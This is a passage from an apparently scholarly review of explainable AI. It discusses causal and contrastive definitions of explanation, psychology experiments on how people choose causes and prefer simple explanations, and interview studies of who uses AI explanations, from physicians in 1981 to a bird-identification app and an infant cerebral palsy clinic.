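Her income and her debts are each an actual cause of the refusal, because the bank would have approved her with an income of £45,000 and the same debts, or with debts of £5,000 and the same income. Her income and telephone number together are not an actual cause. The pair passes AC1 and AC2 but fails AC3, because the telephone number made no difference to the decision.

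Halpern and Pearl's full version of AC2 is more complicated because causes can have backups. In an example Miller borrows from psychology, a woman unlocks a car with her key just before her husband presses the remote control. The remote would have unlocked the door without her key, so the key wrongly fails the simple test for a cause. The full definition lets one hold other facts fixed during the test, such as the fact that the remote didn't unlock the door.

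Even a perfect search for causes would leave the bank with two causes and no way to choose which to mention. Miller therefore distinguishes finding causes, which psychologists call attribution, from explaining. He divides explanation into three parts. The *cognitive process* is working out the causes and selecting some of them. The *product* is the resulting explanation. The *social process is* conveying it to another person until they know enough to understand. Showing someone a chain of causes is attribution, and they may not be able to build an explanation from it.

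Miller complains that much of XAI stops at attribution, which he considers the easiest part of the problem in many cases because the model's causes can be inspected. That seems fair for a short list of rules but not for a model with millions of variables, where it may be very hard to tell whether a post-hoc explanation has found the real causes.

Halpern and Pearl also define explanation, and their definition depends on what the listener already knows, which they represent as the set of situations she considers possible. An explanation must be something that would be an actual cause if it were true, and it must rule out some of those situations. The refused applicant already knows her own income and debts, so repeating them rules out nothing. She doesn't know the bank's rule, which could be part of an explanation because Halpern and Pearl extend their definition to include descriptions of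 the model itself.

Miller later based a definition of contrastive explanation on Halpern and Pearl's original definition of explanation, which Halpern has since changed. The original gives counterintuitive results in many standard examples, and McAreavey and Liu (2023) show in *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* that Miller's version inherits problems from it. They offer two versions that fix these problems while keeping Miller's basic idea. Researchers who want to program contrastive explanations therefore still have to choose among definitions.

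### Explanation as conversation

The psychologist Denis Hilton argued in 1990 that explaining is primarily something people do in conversation. It involves an explainer, a listener and the thing being explained. In Hilton's account, the explainer first diagnoses the cause and then presents it in a way that should close a gap in the listener's knowledge, which a cause the listener already knows can't do, however important it was.

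Hilton held that explanations follow the rules of cooperative conversation, which the philosopher Paul Grice had set out as four groups of maxims. Miller argues that these rules apply to charts and highlighted pictures as much as to speech. Applied to a machine's explanation, they come to something like this:

- *Quality:* say only what you believe to be true and have evidence for. For a program, the nearest equivalent is that the explanation must be true of the model. A bank breaks this maxim if it blames the applicant's income when the model in fact went by her postcode. It also breaks it if it presents LIME's weights, which hold only for applications close to hers, as its general lending policy.
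- *Quantity:* say as much as the listener needs and no more. "You did not meet our criteria" is too little. A list of 20 features with scores is too much for most loan officers, though a developer may need it.
- *Relation:* be relevant. The fly's six legs are irrelevant to a user who asked about beetles.
- *Manner:* be clear, brief and orderly, and avoid ambiguity. "Income, 40 per cent" is brief but ambiguous, and a raw column name such as "dti_12m" means nothing to an applicant.

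People also draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out, because they assume the speaker has told them what they need. If a bank sets LIME to show three features, the applicant may reasonably conclude that nothing else counted, which can be false even if every statement on the screen is true.

All this assumes that the explainer wants to cooperate, but a bank may prefer to protect its trade secrets or avoid a complaint. Miller suggests that when the aim is to win someone's trust, a less likely but more convincing explanation might be better. That conflicts with the maxim of quality, and it would help the party seeking trust more than the person who asked.

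In a conversation, the listener can also ask follow-up questions. Miller imagines a user who is told that the animal in a picture is a spider because it has eight legs, and who then asks why the program counted eight rather than six. The program highlights the legs in the picture. The user asks how it knows that spiders have eight legs, and the program cites its training data. The user then asks why it didn't answer "octopus", and the program replies that it only classifies arthropods. These questions concern the label, the image processing, the training and the program's purpose, and a chart of feature scores would explain only the label.

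In the early 1990s Alison Cawsey built EDGE, a system that explained complex subjects in dialogue, let users interrupt and kept a record of what they seemed to know. Miller notes that its evaluation was anecdotal and involved few people. He also thinks that later XAI research had largely neglected interaction by the time of his review.

A listener who claims to understand an explanation may be wrong. The philosopher Douglas Walton therefore proposed that the explainer end the conversation with a short examination, asking new questions that the listener cannot answer just by repeating what they have heard.

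### From the question to the format

With this theory, a researcher can work out which question an explanation answers. When a bank refuses an application, a feature attribution answers the question of what contributed to the refusal, a counterfactual answers what would have led to approval, and an earlier customer's record answers how similar customers turned out for the bank. It makes little sense to ask which format is best before knowing who wants the explanation and what they want to know. A researcher can also detect some bad explanations without recruiting participants. For example, if the user asked about a beetle and the explanation cites the number of legs, it has failed to answer the question.

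A relevant answer may still not help the person who asked. Miller argues that because people seem "cognitively wired" for contrastive explanations, lay people will find them more intuitive and more valuable. This is a prediction about AI systems, drawn mostly from research on how people explain things to each other. In Lipton's examples of famines and plays, the speaker and the listener share much background knowledge, and each can guess what the other has in mind. There is almost no such common ground between a loan applicant and a statistical model, so the model's explanation may use the wrong foil or compare her with the wrong person. Miller and colleagues argue that even an algorithm derived from social science needs to be tested in experiments with people, because whoever builds it still makes assumptions and trade-offs.

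## Psychology experiments on how people select and judge explanations

The difference condition often leaves several correct answers, as with the spider and the beetle in Miller's example. People have to choose among causes whenever they explain something, and psychologists have run many experiments on which causes people mention and which explanations satisfy them.

### Undoing an accident

Kahneman and Tversky (1981), in *The Simulation Heuristic*, gave students at the University of British Columbia a story about a banker, Mr. Jones. On his way home he brakes hard, as he often does, at an amber light he could easily have driven through. When he sets off again, a teenager on drugs drives a truck into his car and kills him. In one version, he had left work at his regular time but taken an unusual route along the shore to enjoy the view. In the other, he had taken his regular route but left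 early to do some chores. The students then completed a sentence beginning "If only", as his family might have.

| What the first answer changed | Unusual route | Unusual time |
|---|---|---|
| The route | 33 | 8 |
| The time he left work | 2 | 16 |
| Stopping at the amber light | 14 | 19 |
| The teenager being there | 13 | 18 |
| Something else | 3 | 1 |

(The answers slightly outnumber the 62 and 61 students whom Kahneman and Tversky say they tested.)

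Students mostly changed the route when the route was unusual, and the time when the time was unusual. Kahneman and Tversky called this a "downhill" change, because it returns something to normal. They found that people rarely made "uphill" changes, which introduce something unusual. Nobody wrote that Mr. Jones might have reached the junction two or three seconds earlier, although that would have saved him. It was extremely unlikely that the two vehicles would meet at that moment, so people were not simply undoing the least probable event.

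Students' answers also depended on whose relatives they were asked to imagine. In another version, the teenager, Tom, had quarrelled with his father, grabbed some keys from a table and driven off. Of the students who completed the sentence for Tom's relatives, 68 per cent removed Tom from the scene, usually by keeping the keys from him. Only 28 per cent of those who answered for Mr. Jones's relatives mentioned Tom.

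Miller treats this experiment as evidence about how people find causes, but the students were not asked why the man died. Kahneman and Tversky remark on how few of them removed the drugged driver, whom most people would naturally call the cause. However, Hilton (1991), in *A conversational model of causal explanation*, cites later work by Wells and Gavanski, who found that the conditions people were most likely to undo were also the ones they were most likely to judge to be causes.

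### What counts as abnormal

*Knowledge-Based Causal Attribution* (Hilton and Slugoski, 1986) examines how people select causes. It draws on the legal theorists Hart and Honoré for the idea that people cite the abnormal condition as the cause. For example, a train might not have crashed if it had been slower or lighter, or if a rail had not been bent. Trains normally run at that speed and weight without crashing, so people cite the bent rail and treat the train's speed and weight as background.

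The leading theory at the time compared ordinary people to scientists. Suppose Ralph trips over Linda while they are dancing. To find the cause, people would check whether others trip over Linda, whether Ralph trips over other partners and whether he has tripped over her before. They would take the cause to be whatever is present when the effect occurs and absent when it doesn't. But if the answer to all three questions is yes, the effect occurs every time and they can't identify a cause this way.

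Hilton and Slugoski gave people this pattern, and participants concluded that something was special about both Ralph and Linda, even when the two were apart. They also gave people the same pattern about Sally, who buys something at a supermarket. Nearly everyone buys something there, and Sally buys something at nearly every other supermarket. This time participants concluded that nothing was special about Sally or the shop.

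Hilton's explanation is that people fill in a fourth fact, which the experimenters had left out:

| | With Linda | With other partners |
|---|---|---|
| Ralph | trips | trips |
| Other dancers | trip | *sometimes trip* |

Participants know from experience that dancers in general trip only sometimes. Compared with that norm, Ralph and Linda each seem to make a difference. In the supermarket version, the missing entry is "buy something", the same as the other three, so nobody makes a difference. The same statistics therefore led to different explanations, depending on what people already regarded as normal. A designer who wants a program to cite abnormal causes has to supply this knowledge, and the program's training data may not match what its users consider normal.

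Cheng and Novick (1991) proposed a rival account that does not need the idea of abnormality. For a possible cause *i* and an effect *e*, people estimate how much more often the effect occurs with the cause than without it:

ΔP = P(*e* | *i*) − P(*e* | not *i*)

In Cheng and Novick's account, people judge how much difference a factor makes within a *focal set*, the events that the context makes relevant. If every train on the line is heavy, weight makes no difference within that set and counts as a mere condition, while a bent rail makes a large difference. The two accounts differ when a cause is common. If half the rails on the line were bent, a bent rail would hardly be abnormal, so it would fit Hilton and Slugoski's account poorly, but it would still fit Cheng and Novick's because trains would crash more often where they met one. To apply Hilton and Slugoski's account, a designer needs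 to know what users find unusual. Cheng and Novick's requires knowing which cases users have in mind.

People also take the listener into account. In an experiment that Miller describes, Slugoski and colleagues gave participants a police report about George, a young man charged with assault after a school fight. Each participant then explained the assault to someone who already knew about George's character, the circumstances of the fight, or neither. They tended to cite an abnormal factor that the listener didn't know about. *Attribution in conversational context* adds that people who habitually monitor how they come across were no better at this than others, and if anything worse.

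### Recent, controllable and deliberate causes

When several events lead to an outcome, their order affects which one people pick to explain it. Dale Miller and Saku Gunasegaram described two people who each toss a coin and win a prize if the coins match. The first gets heads, the second gets tails, and both lose. Most readers find it easier to imagine the second toss coming out differently, and they expect the second player to feel guiltier, although both tosses contributed equally. Later researchers found the same effect in longer sequences, and a preregistered replication of the coin experiment succeeded.

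People do not always favour the last event. Spellman's *Crediting Causality* (1997) uses four experiments with college students to explain why people tend to see the last event as most causal when the events are independent, and the first when each event brings about the next. She argues that people credit each event with how much it changed the probability of the outcome, given what had already happened. The players have a one in two chance of winning both before and after the first toss, because the second coin can match either side. The second toss then reduces the chance to zero, so it gets all the credit. On this account, the preference for recent events comes from a fairly sensible calculation. The same calculation can favour the first event in a chain, because that event may make the outcome nearly certain and leave little for the others to change.

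Other experiments tested whether people focus on what someone could control. Miller recounts one by Vittorio Girotto and colleagues about a Mr. Bianchi, who comes home late and finds his wife unconscious. She later dies. He was late because of a stop at a bar and three events beyond his control, such as unusual traffic. Participants overwhelmingly chose to mentally undo the stop at the bar, wherever it came in the sequence and whether or not it was normal for him. They undid an unplanned stop less often if an asthma attack had forced him to make it. *Counterfactual thinking about controllable events* (McCloy and Byrne, 2000) reports two experiments in which people undid controllable actions more often when they considered them inappropriate.

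People also tend to prefer deliberate causes. Hilton and colleagues told participants about an accident on an icy road. The water had come from a storm, from someone spilling it by mistake, or from someone spraying the road on purpose. According to Miller, participants rated the deliberate act as the best explanation and the storm as the worst. When both events in the chain were of the same kind, their order mattered little.

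Some of these answers may be about blame. Miller describes another experiment, by Samland and Waldmann, in which a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a cupboard, leaving none, though only assistants are allowed to take them. Participants rated the professor's contribution as more than three times as strong as the assistant's. They seem to have understood "cause" to mean "responsible". A loan applicant who is told that her debts caused a refusal could similarly take the explanation as an accusation.

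Responsibility can also be a matter of degree. The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern score a cause as 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause alone. Suppose a bank refuses anyone who fails either its income test or its debt test. An applicant who fails only the income test would get the loan with a higher income, so *N* is 0 and her income scores 1. If she fails both, a higher income helps only if her debts also fall, so *N* is 1 and her income scores ½. Gerstenberg and Lagnado tested the formula with a game in which teams counted triangles. Miller reports that it was better at predicting how players shared out responsibility than a simple check of whether the team would have won without a given player's error.

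All these experiments infer what people imagined from what they said. Tobias Gerstenberg and colleagues looked for more direct evidence by tracking eye movements. People watched clips of one ball hitting another and judged whether the first had caused the second to go through a gate or prevented it from doing so. Their eyes often followed the path the second ball would have taken without the collision. People who only had to judge the outcome did this much less. This is strong evidence that people simulate what would have happened otherwise when they judge causes, at least in simple physical events.

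But how people imagine an event turning out differently depends on whether they read about it, watched it or experienced it. *Counterfactual thoughts by experienced, observed and narrated events* (Girotto, 2011) describes four studies in which someone chose the harder of two tasks and failed. People who read about it imagined that the person had picked the easier task. Those who watched it or went through it themselves imagined other ways of solving the hard one. Most experiments on mental undoing use readers, but an applicant refused a loan has experienced the event herself. She may wonder how she could have filled in the form better, while a reader would wonder why she didn't try another bank.

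### One cause or two

People also prefer some complete explanations to others. According to the philosopher Paul Thagard's theory of explanatory coherence, people judge an explanation by how well it fits what they already believe and, other things being equal, prefer one that cites fewer causes and explains more facts. Stephen Read and Amy Marcus-Newhall tested this with a story about Cheryl, who feels tired, has gained weight and has an upset stomach. Participants preferred the explanation that she was pregnant to the explanation that she had a virus and mononucleosis and had stopped exercising.

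Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, pointed out that participants may have preferred pregnancy as the explanation because it was more probable, not because it was simpler. Three separate causes are usually less likely to occur together than one pregnancy.

To separate the two, she invented a planet with 750 aliens. An alien called Treda has sore minttels and purple spots. One disease always causes both symptoms, while two other diseases each cause one of them. The first experiment had 48 participants. Of those who weren't told how common the diseases were, 96 per cent chose the single disease.

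In a second experiment, 144 students learned how many aliens had each disease. In one condition, 50 of the 750 aliens had the disease that causes both symptoms, while 225 and 210 had the other two diseases respectively. The chance of having the single disease is 50/750, or 6.7 per cent. The chance of having both of the others, if they are independent, is 225/750 × 210/750, or 8.4 per cent, which makes the complex explanation slightly more likely. In other conditions it was up to ten times as likely. In a third experiment, 108 students saw slides of individual aliens testing positive or negative and had to judge the frequencies for themselves.

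The table compares the share of people who chose the single disease with the share expected if their choices matched the probabilities.

| Odds of one disease against two | Expected | Numbers on paper | Slides of aliens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 1 | 94% | 94% | 96% |
| 9 to 10 | 47% | 89% | 59% |
| 2 to 3 | 40% | 61% | not tested |
| 1 to 2 | 33% | 67% | 56% |
| 1 to 10 | 9% | 39% | 41% |

Participants responded to probability, but they favoured the simple explanation more than the probabilities warranted. Lombrozo estimated that, when given the probabilities in writing, they behaved as if the odds of the simple explanation were about four times their actual value (95 per cent confidence interval 2.3 to 6). For instance, when those odds were 1 to 2, multiplying by four gives 2 to 1, or 67 per cent, which matches the share who chose the simple explanation. The complex explanation had to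 be roughly four or five times as likely as the simple one before half the group would choose it. The estimate assumes that an unbiased group would divide in proportion to the probabilities. If perfect reasoners would instead all choose the likelier explanation, the bias is larger.

The 69 per cent of students who could solve a similar probability problem were not significantly more likely than the others to choose the two diseases, so poor arithmetic does not explain the result. Believing the simple explanation also seems to have distorted people's memories. At odds of 1 to 2, students who had watched the slides and chosen the single disease estimated that 19 per cent of aliens had it. Those who chose the two diseases estimated 8 per cent, and the true figure was about 7 per cent.

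In the last experiment, with 48 students, one group also heard how many aliens had each *pair* of diseases. Only 17 per cent of this group chose the simple explanation, compared with 61 per cent at the same odds before. Another group did not get these numbers but had to pick the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one, and 46 per cent still chose the simple one. So people seem to use simplicity as a substitute for a probability they can't easily work out, and most stop doing so when they are given the figure.

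Later work has narrowed the finding. *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* (Pacer and Lombrozo, 2017) argues that people count only the causes that are themselves unexplained. If a virus led to pneumonia and the pneumonia led to a fever, the explanation has two causes, but people would count only the virus. Bonawitz and Lombrozo (2012) found that preschool children also preferred one cause to two, whereas the adults in their experiments relied almost entirely on probability.

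People sometimes prefer the complex explanation. Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, argue that people take simplicity as a sign that an explanation was likely to begin with, and complexity as a sign that it fits the evidence well. They found a stronger preference for simplicity in physical systems than in social ones, and when causes always produce their effects. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, the preference for simplicity was strong when one or two causes explained two separate effects, as with Treda. It was modest when two causes together produced a single effect, and it reversed under a third arrangement. A refused loan is a single effect with many contributing causes, so Lombrozo's factor of four may not apply to it.

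### Whether probabilities matter

These experiments help clarify Miller's slogan "probabilities probably don't matter". He means that an explanation which cites a cause works better than one which cites a statistic, and that the likeliest explanation isn't always the best one for the listener. He still says outright that truth and likelihood are important. A statistical generalisation can also satisfy people if it comes with a causal explanation of the generalisation itself.

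Miller supports the claim about statistics mostly with examples. In one, from the computer scientists John and Susan Josephson, someone takes a red ball from a bag and asks why it is red. "All the balls in the bag are red" is a poor answer, and "somebody painted it" is a better one. But if the question is why a red ball came out of the bag, the first answer is a good one, because the bag's contents caused that result.

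This second question has a close parallel in machine learning. A model that learned from past loans may refuse an applicant because most people with similar records failed to repay. That statistic would be a poor explanation of why she might default, but it may be a large part of why the model refused her. Miller's advice to cite causes therefore allows the bank to tell her the statistic, as long as it makes clear that the statistic explains the bank's decision and not her own behaviour.

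Miller's example for the claim about likelihood is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. A faulty seal is a better explanation than oxygen in the atmosphere, even though the oxygen was certainly there and the seal was only the probable cause. As Hilton argues, listeners already take the oxygen for granted, but that is no reason to prefer an unlikely explanation to a likely one.

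There is experimental evidence that causal stories can override probability in people's judgments. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, which Lombrozo describes, people estimated the probability that the United States would break off relations with the Soviet Union. They gave a higher figure when the scenario also included a Soviet invasion of Poland before the break. The scenario with the invasion cannot be more likely, because a break for any reason includes every break that follows an invasion. A designer might want to correct this mistake in people's reasoning.

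People can also use statistics well. Hilton reviews experiments in which participants received the full set of frequencies, and their judgements about causes came very close to the results of a proper statistical analysis. These findings and Lombrozo's last experiment suggest that people ignore probabilities mainly when the figures are incomplete or hard to combine.

### Explaining what someone did

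So far the events have mostly been accidents and illnesses. People explain deliberate actions differently, and the psychologist Bertram Malle has developed the most complete account of how they do it. They first decide whether the behaviour was intentional. If it wasn't, they simply cite causes: the loan officer pressed the wrong button because he was tired. If it was, they have three kinds of explanation to choose from:

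- A *reason* is a belief or desire that led the person to act. The officer refused the loan because he thought the applicant would not repay it.
- A *causal history of reasons* lies behind the person's beliefs and desires. He is a cautious man, or his last three borrowers defaulted.
- An *enabling factor* explains how the action succeeded, not why the person wanted to do it. He had the authority to refuse.

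Explaining an action by the person's reasons makes it look rational, while explaining it by a causal history can make the person look less in control. Even small changes of wording can affect how the person comes across. "She went back because the key is in the house" and "She went back because she thinks the key is in the house" give the same reason, but the second suggests that the speaker may disagree with her.

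People prefer different kinds of explanation for failed actions than for successful ones. In a study by John Leddo and colleagues, participants rated "he was hungry and had money in his pocket" as a more likely explanation for Fred going to a restaurant than either half alone, although two things together can't be more likely than one of them. When an action had failed, however, they considered a single cause the better explanation. McClure and Hilton found that what was missing matters more than the goal in these cases, so Fred's lack of money explains why he didn't get a coffee better than his wanting one does. Miller reports Lombrozo's suggestion that a goal cannot explain a failure because nobody intends to fail. If this carries over to AI, a user whose robot has stopped in a corridor will want to know what blocked it rather than be reminded of its goal.

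It is less certain whether findings about how people explain human behavior carry over to machines. In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of two triangles and a circle moving around. Viewers described the shapes as if they had intentions, emotions and personalities. Miller considers this unequivocal evidence that people attribute beliefs and desires to artificial objects, and he agrees with Maartje de Graaf and Malle that people will therefore expect machines to explain themselves in those terms. De Graaf and Malle later found that people used the same basic kinds of explanation for robots' actions as for human actions, but in somewhat different proportions.

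But the shapes in the film moved as if they were chasing and hiding, and robots also move and act, whereas a credit model produces one number. People may describe the model as "thinking" without expecting to hear its reasons, and it has no desires that an honest explanation could report. Malle's categories fit some AI systems better, such as planning programs with explicit goals. Miller points out that even for these programs, "it chose this route because it minimises cost" describes something more like a personality trait than a reason, since the program minimises cost whatever its current goal is.

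### From human habits to machine explanations

Miller concludes that simplicity, generality and fit with prior beliefs matter at least as much as likelihood, and perhaps more when the aim is to win a user's trust. The experiments alone do not support this conclusion, because they show what people prefer, and some of those preferences are mistaken. Students who chose the single disease, for example, later overestimated how common it was. A medical system that catered to the same preference would encourage the same error.

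Lombrozo's task also differs from that of most explainable AI because her participants had to work out which explanation was true. Lombrozo (2016) gives the everyday example of inferring that the butler did it because that would best explain the evidence. This kind of guess is unnecessary when the causes of a program's output can be inspected. If the bank's model used ten features, an explanation that names two of them is an incomplete report of what happened, not a rival theory, and the reason for leaving out the other eight has to be that the reader will understand the shorter version better.

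There is some evidence that irrelevant facts weaken the effect of useful ones on people's judgments. In experiments by Tetlock and Boettger, people predicted a student's grades from the number of hours he studied each week. When they also received irrelevant facts about him, their predictions became less extreme. The effect disappeared when they learned that someone had picked the facts at random, so they had apparently assumed that everything they were told was relevant. A loan officer who gets a list of 20 features could make the same assumption about the 18 that barely mattered.

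Whether a program should copy people's other habits also depends on what the explanation is for. Citing causes that a person can control makes sense for an applicant who wants to succeed next time, but a program that favours them would leave out the age limit in Górski's example, even though knowing about it could help her in court. Citing abnormal causes could help a developer find an odd value in the data, but it could also mislead an applicant with an unusual employment history who was refused because of a low but not unusual income. Nobody has given a good reason for a program to favour the most recently recorded fact.

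The findings are more useful for predicting how people will interpret an explanation, since users will have these habits whether or not the designer caters to them. If people treat "cause" as "blame", the bank can choose another word. If they fall back on simplicity when probabilities are hard to combine, the bank can combine them for the user. In Lombrozo's experiment, this led most people to choose the likelier answer.

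It is unclear how widely even these predictions apply, because the participants were so alike. Lombrozo's participants came from what she calls an elite university, and Spellman's and many of Kahneman and Tversky's were also students. Miller notes that people's tendency to explain things by their inherent features varies with age, expertise and culture. Michael Morris and Kaiping Peng found in 1994 that an American newspaper explained murders more by the killer's character, while a Chinese-language newspaper put more weight on circumstances.

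Computer scientists may also judge explanations differently from other people. Before Lombrozo's study, David Lagnado gave a similar diagnosis problem to 20 computer science graduate students, and none of them preferred the simple explanation when it was less probable. His version stated the combined probabilities and showed each student several cases, which made the right answer easier to see, so the difference from Lombrozo's students may come from the task. But if it comes from their training in computer science, researchers who judge explanations by their own reactions will underestimate how much simple but unlikely explanations appeal to other people.

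## Interviews and observation: who uses explanations and what they ask

Researchers who don't want to rely on their own reactions can interview the people who will use the explanations, or watch them at work. Some AI researchers did this long before the current interest in XAI.

### What physicians wanted in 1981

In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe (1981) surveyed 146 physicians about computer systems that would give them medical advice. Of these, 85 had registered for a course on medical computing at Stanford, and the other 61 were Stanford faculty or affiliated local doctors who had not. Shortliffe had developed MYCIN, which was never used clinically.

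The physicians rated 15 possible requirements from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The system's ability to explain its advice averaged highest, at 1.42. "Should never make an incorrect diagnosis" averaged −0.45, so most did not insist on perfect accuracy. These answers are consistent, because a doctor who can examine the reasons for advice has some chance of catching a mistake.

However, the physicians rated a list of statements written by researchers, so they could say that explanation mattered but not what it should contain. Of these physicians, 46 per cent had never used a computer. They also demanded more as they learned more. Half of those who took the course filled in the questionnaire again afterwards, and the average rating for all 15 requirements had risen from 0.44 to 0.72, although the requirements ranked in much the same order.

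Teach and Shortliffe recommended that systems justify their advice in "understandable and persuasive" terms and adapt the explanation to what the user already knows. Much of this appears again in Miller's review, almost forty years later. Their call for persuasive explanations is more worrying, because a persuasive explanation of bad advice would encourage over-reliance.

### Who received explanations in practice

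Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed about 50 people from some 30 organisations. About 20 were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation tools, and the rest described how their organisations used them. Most of the explanations went to engineers, who used them to debug a model or check it before launch. Of the eight examples the paper lists, five served engineers, three served users (loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators), and none served the person affected.

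One company in the study helped lenders assess credit risk. Before a model went live, risk analysts looked at its feature attributions to check that it relied on the same features a person would. Loan officers could also see the attributions. Applicants could not, although the company hoped to give them access eventually. A typical explanation would have been that the applicant's age accounted for 55 per cent of the outcome.

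The interviewees had several reasons for keeping explanations in-house:

- The explanations often disagreed with experts' judgement, sometimes because the model had learned a misleading correlation. A company that analysed drivers' faces found that its detector for raised cheeks was looking at the mouth, because people raise their cheeks when they smile. An engineer can use this information to fix the model, but it would only puzzle a driver.
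- Some explanations took too long to compute. An insurer wanted to show customers which past drivers had most influenced their premium. The calculation was slow, and it mostly returned outliers who had influenced everyone's premium.
- Counterfactual explanations could describe combinations of features that no real person has.
- Some explanations might let outsiders reconstruct private data.
- Many organisations had not decided what they wanted an explanation for.

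Only the last of these looks like neglect. The others suggest that some companies withheld explanations because they could see the available ones were not good enough for outsiders. Most of the organisations describing their use of explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that promotes good practice, so they probably cared more about explanation than the average company.

Later studies suggest that debugging is now one purpose among several. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 59 per cent of respondents wanted to understand patterns in their data, 59 per cent to increase trust and 53 per cent to debug a model. Only 9 per cent mentioned complying with regulations. The two samples are too different to establish a trend.

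For *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 engineers, data scientists and product staff at nine news organisations, including the BBC and Der Spiegel. Seven of the nine personalised what readers saw, but even these rarely prioritised explanation because day-to-day operations came first. Some had built visual tools that helped engineers discuss the recommendations with journalists.

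These studies mostly asked people who build AI systems. *Perspectives on Explanation Formats From Two Stakeholder Groups in Germany* (2025) points out that little research compares how developers and end users see the explanations in a real system. The paper covers dairy farmers and the companies that supply their software.

### A bank of users' questions

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, tried to find out what users ask. (This is Sarah Miller, not the Miller who wrote the review.) They started from existing explanation methods and worked out which questions each could answer. With some additions from earlier research, this gave them nine categories, shown here with invented questions about a loan:

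| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Input | What data did the bank train the model on? |
| Output | What does this score mean, and how should I use it? |
| Performance | How often is the model wrong? |
| How | How does it judge applications in general? |
| Why | Why did it refuse this applicant? |
| Why not | Why didn't it approve her? |
| What if | What would it answer if she had no debts? |
| How to be that | What would have to change for it to approve her? |
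| How to still be this | How much could change without affecting the answer? |

Liao and colleagues then interviewed 20 designers who worked on AI products at IBM. Before seeing the prepared questions, the designers listed the questions their users asked. The interviews produced 170 user questions, of which 124 fitted the nine categories. Of the 46 that did not fit, 22 made sense only for a particular product, such as a request to summarise an article. The remaining 24 included questions about how the system would change over time, what its terms meant, why it used a certain feature, and what other people's experience with it had been.

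Existing methods did not always answer a question well, even when it fitted a category. Designers often gave top priority to "why" and "why not", which shared a card in the interviews. They said that users asked these questions when a result surprised them. Several complained that the available methods answered only "why". One had tried LIME on a tool that predicted clothing sales. LIME could show that a pair of trousers would sell badly because it was boot cut, but not whether a skinny cut would have sold better.

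Questions about data often concerned its limits: how large the sample was, whether it was biased and what was missing. Designers were reluctant to show accuracy figures because users couldn't tell from a percentage whether the system was good enough for their task.

Designers mentioned only three "what if" and "how to be" questions, although researchers had already developed many methods for producing counterfactual explanations. This may be because most of the products helped professionals analyse data or make decisions. A loan officer, for example, has much less reason than the applicant to ask what would turn a refusal into an approval.

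The study's main weakness is that Liao and colleagues interviewed designers from a single company and no users, as they acknowledge. The question bank has still been influential, and *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021) bases a procedure for design teams on it.

### Twenty users of a bird app

In *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 people who used Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds from photos and sound recordings. The participants ranged from beginners to ornithologists, and from people who knew nothing about AI to people who worked with it every day.

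In a survey adapted from the question bank, the 20 participants said they were curious about almost everything. When interviewers then asked how hard they would work to find the answers, ten said they would not make much effort. A questionnaire alone would have overstated how much they wanted those answers.

They showed more interest in information that would help them use the app. Eight wanted to know how confident it was in an identification, and six wanted to know what it could and could not do. In the IBM interviews, by contrast, designers repeatedly dismissed confidence scores as unhelpful. A percentage may be more useful for identifying birds than for making business decisions, or the designers may have misjudged their users. Some participants had already explored "what if" questions without any explanation tool, by playing the app other animals' sounds or removing the location from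 a photo to see whether the answer changed.

Kim and colleagues then showed them mock-ups of four kinds of explanation for three real identifications, two of them wrong. One was a saliency map. Another showed similar photos from the training data, and a third listed features such as "long beak" with a score for each. The last drew boxes around parts of the bird and matched them to the same parts in other photos. Fourteen participants named this last kind as a favourite, often because it resembled how birders teach each other.

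Ten participants found the saliency map too coarse, and a common complaint was that it highlighted the whole bird. One asked why the highlighted region was important. In one photo, the app had mistaken a marsh wren for a house wren. Marsh wrens have a white eyebrow that house wrens lack, and one participant noticed that the map had not highlighted the eyebrow.

Fourteen participants wanted explanations to help them get better at identifying birds themselves, twice as many as wanted them for deciding when to trust the app. Four hoped to learn to take photos that the app could identify more easily. Researchers had paid less attention to these uses than to trust.

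The researchers had no access to Merlin's model, so they drew the explanations themselves. The participants' preferences are therefore about the format. A real explanation in that format might be less tidy or might misdescribe the model. Two participants who knew about XAI raised this problem. Two others worried that when Merlin misidentified a bird, a convincing explanation would lead beginners to learn the wrong identification.

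### Nine infants in a Norwegian clinic

For *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2026), Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues followed a development team for 18 months as it built and tested a system that predicts an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. Sporsem spent 73 hours in the clinic with the clinicians, three of whom tested the system.

The developers first asked the clinicians what explanations they would need, and showed them mock-ups to help, but the clinicians couldn't say. So the developers gave them the prediction without an explanation and waited to see what they would ask. To protect the infants, the clinicians saw the prediction only after they had decided on further treatment.

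The clinicians asked no questions about the first infant, because the predicted risk was 1 per cent and they agreed with it. The predicted risk for the second infant was also 1 per cent, but the clinicians were slightly worried and had decided to call the child back. One of them, Hanne, asked whether she could see what the model had seen in the video, to find out whether they were "thinking alike".

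The developers then watched the clinicians disagree about an infant. One clinician replayed the same ten seconds of video until the other two saw the signs too, and none of them put into words what they were looking at. This gave the developers the idea for a graph of the predicted risk for every five seconds of video.

The system estimated the third infant's risk at 8 per cent, and Hanne wondered why it wasn't 0 or 1. The graph rose in the last 30 seconds, so she and a colleague watched those seconds again and noticed a clenched fist. This can be a sign of cerebral palsy, but without other signs it is usually a coincidence. Hanne could then compare her judgement with the model's, and the clinicians used the graph in the same way for the remaining infants.

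The hardest case was the eighth infant, whose predicted risk was 76 per cent although the clinicians thought it was low. Hanne first thought she had missed something. She watched the video again and did a further assessment of the infant's movements, and the infant did badly on it. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy but decided to watch the child more closely.

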